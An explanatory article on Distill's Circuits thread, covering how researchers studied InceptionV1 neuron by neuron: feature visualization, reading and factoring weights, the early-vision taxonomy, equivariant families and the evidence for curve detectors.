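# The Distill Circuits thread: studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron

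## What was the Circuits thread, and how does one study a network neuron by neuron?

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles published by the online machine-learning journal Distill between 10 March 2020 and 8 April 2021. In it, researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, tried to explain how one neural network, the image classifier InceptionV1, works. They examined its neurons, singly or in small groups, along with its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. On the thread's index page, they counted around 10,000 neurons, which they thought a group could manage, and proposed to study them one by one.

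A training procedure sets the weights of such a network by adjusting them in small steps until the network labels most of its example images correctly. Training doesn't explain how the resulting program works, and interpretability is the field that tries to do so. In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that most work in the field aimed at a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. They wanted to know what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights.

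*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared studying a network to reverse engineering a large compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. The instructions in such a program don't make sense until one works out what each stored value stands for, and the same order applies to a network. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah split the job into two difficult steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them.

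### The network and its parts

Google researchers trained InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a public dataset with about 1.2 million training images and a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, and most of its computation consists of one operation repeated at many places in the image.

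A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. The grid of numbers for each color is called a channel. A convolution lays a small block of weights, called a filter, over one patch of the image. It multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. The results from all positions form a new grid, which is one channel of the layer's output. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer spans all the channels it receives.

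A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution, replacing every negative number with zero and leaving the others unchanged. Each number is called the pre-activation before this step and the activation after it. Without a step like this, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single larger one, so stacking layers would gain nothing.

A small example shows both operations. The input is a greyscale strip three pixels high and five wide. Every row is 0, 0, 10, 10, 0, which makes a bright bar on a dark background. The filter is three by three, with −1, 0, 1 in every row, and the bias is −5. The filter fits on the strip in three places.

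| Filter lies on | Each row gives | Sum of three rows | Pre-activation (sum − 5) | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| columns 1 to 3 (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| columns 2 to 4 (0, 10, 10) | 10 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| columns 3 to 5 (10, 10, 0) | −10 | −30 | −35 | 0 |

This filter detects a change from dark to bright, going from left to right. At the other end of the bar, the change is from bright to dark, so the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Detecting both edges requires a second filter with the signs reversed.

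In the Circuits thread, a "neuron" is a whole channel, the same small detector applied at every position in the image. The count of 10,000 neurons is therefore a count of detectors and doesn't depend on the image's size. A neuron "fires" wherever its activation is above zero, but the researchers often plotted pre-activations because these also show how close a silent neuron is to firing. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that neuron 379 of layer mixed3b, written 3b:379, has an average pre-activation of about −200 and fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset.

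InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine larger blocks follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b, and each splits into four parallel branches. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to what the parallel sequences compute. One branch is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. Two others use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels sharply (a bottleneck), then apply a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution, which would need far more computation without the reduction. The fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood (max pooling), then applies a 1×1 convolution. The block stacks the four outputs and passes them all to the next block. The branches differ a good deal in size. For example, the 5×5 branch supplies 32 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a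 and 96 of the 480 in mixed3b.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The result is an artificial picture that makes the neuron fire about as strongly as it can. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, valued the method for giving causal evidence, since any pixel that differs from the original noise does so because the change made the neuron fire more. A variant optimizes several pictures at once and rewards them for differing from one another, so if the neuron responds equally well to two unrelated things, both should appear.

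The pictures show what activates the neuron most strongly, though, and it could behave differently at ordinary strengths. A second kind of stimulus might excite it so weakly that the optimization never produces it. Researchers therefore also collect dataset examples, which are real images or crops that activate the neuron. The simplest version uses only images that activate it strongly, while more careful versions include a range of strengths.

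Real images have the opposite weakness, because many features appear in them together. Olah illustrated this in his talk with neuron 409 of mixed4b. The images that excite it most show dogs' heads, but a neuron that detected only snouts, or a type of fur found only on heads, would also respond to those images. Feature visualization helped to distinguish these possibilities, because the optimized picture combined a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a head.

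A tuning curve is a narrower test. It plots a neuron's response as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a drawn line. If the neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, the plot has a single bump. Neuroscientists use the same kind of plot for cells in the visual cortex, and Olah and colleagues credited Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use it. The method extends easily to a whole family, meaning the neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing. When the experimenter rotates one stimulus through a full circle, the family's bumps should follow one another around the circle. If the experimenter varies two properties together, the curve becomes a heat map.

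To plot a tuning curve, a researcher must first guess which property matters, usually from feature visualization and dataset examples. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of argument that the curve detectors do detect curves, including these three methods.

### Reading the weights between neurons

Researchers have long displayed the weights of a network's first layer as small pictures, which is easy because those weights connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the input image. Deeper weights connect to the channels of an earlier hidden layer, so a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.3 from channel 89 without knowing what channel 89 detects. *Visualizing Weights* states that, to the best of the group's knowledge, nobody had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms before the Circuits project.

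The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, earlier channel and later channel. Choosing one neuron from each layer leaves a small grid of weights, five by five for a 5×5 convolution. When the earlier neuron fires at a given offset, it excites the later one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The Circuits articles show these grids with a feature visualization of the neuron at each end, which identifies the neuron as a variable name would in code. For instance, a car detector in mixed4c has positive weights from window detectors near the top of their grids and from wheel detectors near the bottom of theirs.

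InceptionV1's bottlenecks make it harder to read the weights between neurons. Each one compresses many channels into a few, which tend to carry mixtures that are hard to interpret. The Circuits researchers preferred to skip the bottlenecks by multiplying the weights on either side and reading the product as one set of connections, the expanded weights. Suppose an early neuron has weight 2 to bottleneck channel A and −1 to channel B, and A and B have weights 3 and 4 to a later neuron at some offset. The expanded weight at that offset is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. In practice, the researchers obtained the same quantity by replacing each non-linear step with the nearest linear one and taking gradients through the network.

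Multiplying the weights of the two convolutions leaves out the ReLU between them. If the pre-activation of channel A is negative at some position, nothing passes through A there, whatever the product of the weights. *Zoom In* acknowledges this, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says more bluntly that the linear version is not a great approximation of the model's behaviour. The latter paper argues that it still gives a reasonable idea of how the later neuron would have changed if the neurons in between had been firing.

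Sometimes the approximation fails completely. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their patch and smooth texture on the other. Let L be the amount of fine texture on the left and R the amount on the right. In a simplified case, one neuron computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and a boundary detector in the next layer adds the two. With L = 3 and R = 1, the boundary detector receives 2, and it receives 2 again if the values are swapped. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (L − R) + (R − L), which is zero for every image. *Visualizing Weights* reports a real case in which neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector 3b:345, yet its expanded weights to 3b:345 are nearly zero. Anyone who read only the expanded weights would conclude that the two neurons were unrelated. The article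 mentions workarounds, such as computing the gradient for one particular image or finding the largest gradient that any input can produce, but leaves them for later work.

The number of weights is another difficulty. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights to mixed3a alone. These weights form a table with one row for each of the 25 positions and one column for each of the 256 earlier neurons. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates the table as a sum of a few parts, each the product of a spatial pattern and a fixed mixture of neurons. The group used a one-sided version. The amounts in the mixture must be non-negative, so they show how much of each neuron it contains. The spatial pattern can take either sign, so the same mixture can excite at one position and inhibit at another. With three parts, coloured red, green and blue, one can view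 an approximation of all 6,400 weights in a single 5×5 picture.

How much the compression loses depends on the neuron. Two parts, one for high-frequency texture and one for low, account for much of the wiring of a family of high-low frequency detectors. For a boundary detector, the basic method combines inputs of opposite direction into one part, which can then be as hard to read as the bottleneck it was meant to avoid. The parts also differ from one neuron to the next, so anyone trying to understand the whole network has to translate them back into neurons.

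When the authors looked at individual connections, they generally chose the largest, but there is usually also a long tail of small ones. *Visualizing Weights* concedes that nobody knows how much these small weights matter. Every circuit diagram in the thread shows a selection like this, which limits how much any one diagram can prove.

### Three claims, one model from biology

Olah and colleagues built the project on three claims about neural networks in general:

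1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights that run between them, often fewer than a dozen features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The authors called this universality.

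In the first two claims, they also said that researchers can rigorously study and understand these objects. They called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and said that others had suggested versions of the first and third before. They offered the claims partly as advice on useful ways to look at a network.

Olah and colleagues modeled their list of claims on three that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, which became an early version of cell theory. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure and organization in living things, and that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of the organism. Biologists kept both ideas. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be false, because a clear statement gives others something to test. Schwann's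 error was also a warning that their own claims might be wrong.

The three claims began with different amounts of support. The group had spent thousands of hours studying neurons, which supported the first claim. Olah said in his talk that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The belief that a typical neuron is understandable therefore rested on less than a third of one network, and on the group's own judgement of what counts as understanding. Sceptics argued that networks rely mostly on texture, or on patterns that people cannot perceive, and that researchers misread neurons that look meaningful. The group also knew of counterexamples such as neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If one such polysemantic neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single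 weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

Under the first claim, features may be directions, so a feature spread over several neurons (superposition) does not refute it, though it makes studying the network neuron by neuron less promising. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features, and found more curve detectors that nobody could see by inspecting single neurons.

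Universality, the third claim, had the least support. The researchers had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and had found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate strongly, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would. The project also depended least on this claim. If it held in full, researchers could hope for something like a periodic table of visual features that applied to every model. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few networks of particular importance to society and study each from scratch.

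### Interpretability as a natural science

*Zoom In* also used the history of microscopy to defend qualitative research. According to the paper, microscopes existed for about fifty years without making much difference to science, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a seventeenth-century book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke made this qualitative discovery by looking closely and drawing what he saw, without measuring an effect or outperforming a rival method. Olah and colleagues sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that outsiders found their work too qualitative to count as science, and replied that a young field may have to begin this way.

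The Circuits researchers drew on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which distinguishes normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from science without a shared paradigm. Interpretability seemed to them to lack one. Its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to tell a good result from a bad one.

People from deep learning tended to want a benchmark that scores how well an interpretability method performs, while people from human-computer interaction preferred user studies, which test whether explanations help the people who read them. The Circuits researchers objected that both measure whether a method is useful, not whether its statements about the network are true. They proposed to study the network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims about it that an experiment could prove wrong.

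Claims about a circuit of a few neurons are easier to formulate and test than claims about a whole network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In an example from Olah's talk, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. If the removal had changed nothing, or had affected left-facing animals equally, that would have been evidence against the group's interpretation of the neuron.

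This approach is narrow in scope. A true statement about twelve neurons is little help in predicting what the classifier will do with a given photograph, as "Zoom In" acknowledges. In March 2020, the paper could only express the hope that, with enough effort, one could break statements about the whole model down into statements about circuits. The comparison with Hooke explains why early work might be qualitative, but it gives no reason to think that these observations will add up to a theory.

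### The format and the nine articles

A single family of neurons is an odd and narrow subject for an ordinary machine-learning paper, but the authors thought short articles on single circuits or small families were the natural unit of publication. Distill set up the thread as a publishing experiment, a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. The index page labelled the content early-stage exploratory research and included a warning that the format might turn out to be terrible. Distill planned to try two threads and then reconsider. It also published the second, which was about self-organizing systems.

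The journal invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields to run alongside the articles. *Branch Specialization*, for example, carries one by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, who welcomed the findings and suggested experiments. Anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel, propose an article or ask for a small project. The channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 by the end of January 2021, although Olah said in his talk that only about 20 people were active. Previous authors in the thread decided which proposals to accept, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed. This kept the threshold for publication low, but it also left much of the selection to people already committed to the approach.

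The nine articles appeared in this order:

- **10 March 2020.** *Zoom In* sets out the three claims and the case for studying networks at this scale.
- **By April 2020,** when the newsletter Dynamically Typed covered it. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the neurons of the first five layers into families.
- **Later in 2020.** *Curve Detectors* tests whether ten neurons of mixed3b really detect curves.
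- **8 December 2020.** Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe neurons that are rotated, rescaled or recoloured copies of one another, and the matching symmetry in their weights.
- **27 January 2021.** *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines a family that the authors had not expected to find.
- **30 January 2021.** Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, read the method of curve detection from the weights and rebuild it by hand.
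- **4 February 2021.** *Visualizing Weights* collects the techniques for displaying and interpreting weights.
- **5 April 2021.** *Branch Specialization* asks why neurons of one kind gather in the same branch.
- **8 April 2021.** Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, investigate horizontal stripes in the weights of the final convolutional layer.

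## How were the first 1,056 neurons sorted into families?

The thread's second article, an overview of early vision in InceptionV1, covers the network's first five layers. They have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons, a total of 1,056, or a little over a tenth of the network. The researchers started with these layers because they were the easiest to study. Their circuits are only a few steps deep, and the layers have few enough neurons for one person to look at them all.

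The article grew out of Chris Olah's project of thinking at least briefly about every neuron in InceptionV1. The group sorted each neuron by looking at its feature visualization and dataset examples, the earlier neurons that feed it, and the later neurons that use it. They put neurons that seemed to detect the same thing in different orientations or colours into one family. The article has no formal rule for membership and no measure of how often two people sorting separately would agree.

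### From edges to heads

Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors together make up 85% of the first layer, conv2d0, or about 54 of its 64 neurons, according to Dynamically Typed. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim, and it responds to edges at one angle. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side of its patch and a roughly opposite hue on the other.

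The first layers of every vision model the group had looked at were much alike, but InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than most. The group suspected that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly, because Google's researchers built the network before batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which make deep networks easier to train, were in general use. A later version from the TF-Slim software library uses batch normalization and has cleaner first-layer weights.

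The Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, which together can detect edges that one filter misses. In the earlier worked example with the bright bar, the filter gave activations of 25, 25 and 0, so it missed the edge where bright turns to dark. With the signs reversed and the same bias, the activations are 0, 0 and 25. A neuron that adds the two filters' activations gets 25 at all three positions and detects both edges.

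Each complex Gabor neuron in the second layer, conv2d1, has positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including opposite pairs. It therefore responds to an edge at that angle largely regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is darker. Some cells in the visual cortex behave similarly, and neuroscientists call them complex cells. The same layer has colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0, and Gabor-like neurons that are less selective for a single angle.

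The third layer, conv2d2, is a 3×3 convolution, so its neurons can combine edge fragments from neighbouring positions into simple shapes. About a quarter of them detect lines. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects a very small circle. These detectors are still crude and fire moderately even when the shape is incomplete. Texture and colour detectors also become a major group in this layer. Some respond to hatching, some to coarse or fine texture, and some to one colour surrounded by another, a pattern called center-surround.

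The neurons in mixed3a are much more varied than those in earlier layers. Their families include curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which later articles examine closely, and neurons that compare colour with the absence of colour. Earlier colour neurons mostly compared a hue with its near-opposite. One of the new neurons detects black-and-white patches, and almost all its large weights are negative. A simplified version would compute ReLU(4 − 2c), where c is the total activation of the colour detectors that feed it. It would output 4 for a grey patch, 2 for a faintly coloured one with c = 1, and 0 whenever c is 2 or more. In logical terms, the neuron computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR any other colour). "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" suggests that such neurons help the network recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories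 than in others.

A family's name describes what excites its neurons, which may differ from what the network uses them for. Triangle detectors, also in mixed3a, form from line detectors and respond to triangles. But the neurons that receive their output often seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to find convex boundaries.

Nearly half of the catalogued neurons are in mixed3b, a layer with both simple and sophisticated features. Its boundary detectors combine several cues that one object ends and another begins, such as a change of colour or texture, although at first they look like more edge detectors. They mostly respond whichever direction the change runs. The researchers sometimes found it useful to think of these neurons as the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors one layer earlier. Training creates a feature only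 if later layers can use it, so a later family can explain why an earlier one exists.

Other mixed3b neurons combine curves into circles, spirals, S-shapes and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out. "Evolutes", a term the group borrowed from geometry and gave a new meaning, are arrangements of curves that face away from the middle. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, which the group thought was probably a feature specific to ImageNet, with its many dogs. Other neurons crudely detect very small heads. Many neurons in this layer fit no neat category. Some, for example, seem partway to detecting a particular part of an animal but still respond to much else.

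### Sorting before there is a theory

The authors acknowledged that the sorting was rough, calling the families ad hoc and human-defined. They suspected that some families were "real", while others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. Some neurons became the subject of entire articles, but many received only a few minutes of attention. The families were mainly meant to help researchers find their way around the network and to break it into pieces that people could discuss and divide among themselves. *Curve Circuits* used the families this way in a figure that shows how those in early vision connect, leading up to the curve detectors.

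The authors cited Dmitri Mendeleev to defend sorting neurons without a theory. According to a well-known story, he wrote each element's properties on a card and kept rearranging the cards, as in solitaire, until he arrived at the periodic table. The authors noted that some historians doubt the cards existed. They also pointed out that biologists classified species long before evolution and genetics explained why the classifications worked.

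These precedents show that a classification can come before its theory. But both are successes chosen with hindsight, and a bad classification may look just as orderly in its early years. Mendeleev's table won chemists over largely because it left gaps for unknown elements that they later discovered. A taxonomy of neurons would need to make a similar prediction about facts that nobody used to draw it up. The authors left open whether their families reflected fundamental clusters or an arrangement that was helpful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

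### The cat detector that detects whiskers

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had already described an automatic way to label neurons, called Network Dissection. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the regions that show particular concepts. The method finds the regions where a neuron fires most strongly and measures how well they match the regions marked for each concept. The score is intersection over union, which is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. The best-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label if its score passes a threshold.

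The threshold can be low. One published analysis of a layer with 384 neurons used a threshold of 0.04. Suppose a neuron's regions and the regions marked "grass" each cover 100 pixels and share 8. Together they cover 192, so the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04, even though 92% of the neuron's area lies outside the grass. In the published analysis, 110 of the 384 neurons passed, and the highest score for grass was 0.12.

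"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" compared its own labels for mixed3b with those from Network Dissection. Judging by dataset examples, many neurons seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection had labeled them as something else, with only a weak correlation. The label was often an object that a layer so close to the input could hardly detect. For example, the label that best matched neuron 3b:372 was "cat", but the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

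A method that chooses from a fixed list has to return the nearest entry, which for whiskers is probably "cat". A person can write a new description, which helps in early layers, where many features have no everyday name. But Network Dissection applies one explicit procedure to every neuron, and anyone can repeat it. The whisker interpretation is based on how the neuron's pictures looked to a few researchers, and the overview describes no experiment that tested it.

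Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found further reason to doubt the automatic labels. They examined neurons in GoogLeNet and another classifier, VGG-16, that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. These neurons had low hit rates, failing to fire for many images of the object, and high false-alarm rates, often firing for images without it. This result doesn't show that the names people chose by hand are accurate, and nobody had tested most of those names in a similar way.

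### Families as transformed copies

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues described many of the families as sets of transformed copies of one feature. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Here, x is an image, f(x) is the list of neuron responses, and g acts on that list by rearranging it. Transforming the image therefore rearranges the responses without otherwise changing them.

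Suppose ten curve detectors are spaced 36 degrees apart, and an image gives detector 1 an activation of 8, detector 2 an activation of 3 and the others zero. Rotating the image by 36 degrees should then give detector 2 an activation of 8 and detector 3 an activation of 3. Real families follow this pattern only approximately, and some are missing a member.

The article reports several kinds of transformation:

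| Transformation | Examples | Where or how it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, high-low frequency detectors | Mostly in early layers. A line repeats after 180 degrees and a hatch texture after 90. |
| Scale | Circles | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | Center-surround colour detectors | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Colour-contrast detectors | Swapping the two opposite hues is equivalent to turning the pattern by 180 degrees. |
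| Reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | Common in the middle layers, where rotated copies become less prominent |
| Other changes | Long and short snouts, human and dog versions of a feature, camera perspective | The perspective example comes from a network trained on Places365. |

The formal definition doesn't cover the "other changes", because no simple operation on pixels can turn a human face into a dog's. Olah and colleagues still included such pairs because they seemed to be essentially the same phenomenon.

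The weights are symmetric too. When a family of rotated detectors gets its input from neurons that respond equally at every angle, each member has the same pattern of weights, rotated to its own orientation. The arrangement can also be reversed, with rotated detectors feeding a neuron that responds equally at every angle. One such circuit builds center-surround detectors from green-purple contrast detectors.

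A simplified version with made-up weights shows how it works. Four contrast detectors respond to a border between purple and green, with the green to the right, below, to the left or above. A later neuron is to detect a green spot on a purple background. Left of the spot's centre, the border has green on its right. Above the centre, it has green below, and so on around the spot. The later neuron therefore needs these weights:

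| Contrast detector | Weight +1 at | Weight −1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Green to the right | left of centre | right of centre |
| Green below | above centre | below centre |
| Green to the left | right of centre | left of centre |
| Green above | below centre | above centre |

Each row is the previous row rotated a quarter turn clockwise. A green spot activates all four detectors at their positive positions, so with activations of 1 the sum is 4. A straight border down the left side of the patch, with green to its right, activates only the first detector at a position with a non-zero weight, so the sum is 1. If the border is rotated 90 degrees to run along the top, with green below it, the second detector contributes 1 instead. The response is the same at both angles because the weights rotate along with the detectors.

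When the neurons at both ends of a circuit come in transformed copies, the weight between two neurons depends on how they relate to each other. Olah and colleagues wrote the rule as W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where T is the transformation. If both neurons shift by the same angle or the same step around the colour wheel, the weight should stay the same, except that its spatial pattern rotates to match. For example, a center-surround detector in one layer excites a detector for the same hue in the next, inhibits detectors for slightly different hues, and has near-zero weights to detectors for very different hues. In another circuit, colour contrast detectors of every hue excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. The line detector's weights therefore depend on the rotation of the contrast detectors but not on their hue.

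A rule like this can save researchers a lot of work. Ten detectors in one layer and ten in the next have 100 sets of weights between them, but only ten possible differences in angle. If the symmetry were exact, understanding ten sets would be enough to understand all 100. Olah and colleagues compared this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program and having to understand it only once.

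Convolution already provides the largest reduction of this kind, since one neuron covers every position in the image. Olah and colleagues estimated that a comparable feature in an animal's visual system would involve tens of thousands of separate neurons. They considered this reduction one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists and a key reason why a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 was plausible.

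The neat diagrams may not be typical. For the hue and curve circuits, the authors acknowledged selecting neurons whose weights made the pattern easy to see. They also had to find the families first, which took a lot of searching through neurons. One member of a family may have slightly different connections or an odd exception, and anyone who assumes perfect symmetry will miss it.

### Testing the symmetry

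Olah and colleagues also predicted that, if the families reflected what the task requires, a network with rotated copies of neurons built in would learn similar features. Such a network ties its weights together to enforce rotated copies, much as convolution enforces shifted copies. They trained one roughly inspired by InceptionV1 on ImageNet, with half its neurons in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half unaffected by rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors.

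The authors called this a successful and fairly non-trivial prediction, and it is the closest the taxonomy came to predicting something unseen, as Mendeleev did from the gaps in his periodic table. The evidence is that curves and fur partings appeared among the features that the network's design did not fix. The rotated copies don't count as evidence, because the design forced them to form. However, the same group judged the resemblance by eye, and the article gives no count of the families without a counterpart. The network was also an imperfect stand-in for a good classifier, because nobody had tuned it and its test accuracy was "abysmal".

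In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) later measured equivariance on a much larger scale, across hundreds of trained image classifiers. Their method rotates an image by a tiny angle, runs the network, rotates the output back if it is still a spatial map, and measures how much the result differs from the output for the original image. The Lie derivative is the rate of this change as the angle approaches zero. If it is zero for every image, the network is perfectly equivariant to rotation. They also measured equivariance to other transformations, including shifts and changes of scale.

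Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. After training, vision transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks, although they lack convolution's built-in treatment of shifts. This supports the broad claim that networks learn symmetries that nobody designed into them. Gruver and colleagues also traced much of the remaining error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid of numbers to represent appears as a false, coarser pattern. Non-linear steps such as the ReLU can cause aliasing, so even perfectly symmetric weights would not make a network exactly equivariant.

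Gruver and colleagues called the Distill group's findings on rotation fascinating, but considered the method limited because it required people to inspect neurons by hand. Their own measurement doesn't replace that inspection. Their published sample code rotates each neuron's map back into place but doesn't exchange one neuron for another. When an image of a curve turns, activity in a perfect family passes from one member to the next, and this code would count that change as an error. The study therefore tests whether whole networks handle transformations consistently, but doesn't measure how closely the neurons in any one family match.

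### The released data and what remains online

The group published the taxonomy as five JSON files, one for each layer, so that others could use the families in their own programs. Readers could also click on any neuron in the overview to see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Anyone who suspected the group of picking convenient circuits could use this weight explorer to look at the rest. Several of the thread's articles came with code notebooks that reproduce their results.

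OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in a small set of commonly studied vision models (its announcement says eight in one place and nine in another). The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) reported the release in April of that year. Each neuron had its own link, so researchers could show exactly which neuron a claim was about, and in which of the five versions of InceptionV1. Generating the images for a whole network could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, but once they were on the site, checking a neuron took seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI said this speed helped the group discover unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.

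OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but that doesn't show that the tool itself was. Some of the same material is available elsewhere. Distill's appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on the technique, was online in June 2026 with images of every neuron from mixed3a to mixed5b. That includes 736 of the 1,056 neurons in the taxonomy and leaves out the first three layers. Shin's interactive playground, named *Feature Visualization* after the article, offered more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units in the same month. Another independent site, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, was online in August 2026. It is designed to show an optimized image for each neuron with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and a note that such pictures are evidence and not definitive labels.

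## How do we know that the curve detectors detect curves?

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are probably the best characterised neurons in InceptionV1, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Nearly everyone agreed that the first layer of an image classifier detects edges, but many researchers doubted that later layers really detect ears, cars or faces. The Circuits group chose curve detectors because they fell between these cases, since detecting a curve is a modest step up from detecting an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by program, and these neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can follow every connection back to the input. *Curve Detectors* was meant to persuade sceptics that at least these detectors exist or, failing that, to clarify where the two sides disagreed.

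The sceptics had some reason for doubt. InceptionV1 was trained to classify photographs, with no explicit objective to detect curves. Detecting curves in all kinds of natural images is also a hard problem, which classical computer vision has arguably never solved.

Olah and colleagues defined curve detectors narrowly. A curve detector in mixed3b responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. It responds somewhat more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The orientation is the direction in which the curve bulges, so it repeats only after a full turn. Neurons that combine curves into circles, spirals or S-shapes don't count, nor do detectors of straight lines or sharp corners.

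### Four claims and seven arguments

It is fairly easy to show that an image contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly, but the same could be true of a clock detector, since most clocks have round rims. *Curve Detectors* therefore distinguishes four stronger claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, not something that tends to appear alongside curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the neurons together cover every orientation.

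Olah and colleagues had already listed seven arguments in *Zoom In*. The table shows which claim each one bears on.

| Argument | Observation | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite the neuron reliably contain curves. | Causality, and partly purity |
| 2. Dataset examples | Strong responses come from curves at the expected orientation, moderate ones from flawed or tilted curves. | Purity |
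| 3. Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the neuron near one orientation, on various backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly. | Generality, and partly causality |
| 4. Joint tuning | As an image turns, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next one starts. | Family |
| 5. Feature implementation | The weights contain a readable method of detecting curves and no obvious second cause of firing. | Purity and causality |
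| 6. Feature use | The later neurons that use the output detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. | None of the four directly |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | Weights that the researchers set by hand produce similar responses. | Backs up argument 5 |

Arguments 5 to 7, which include the hand-built imitation in *Curve Circuits*, depend on reading the weights. Argument 6 addresses a different objection, that the neuron responds to curves but the network may use it for something else.

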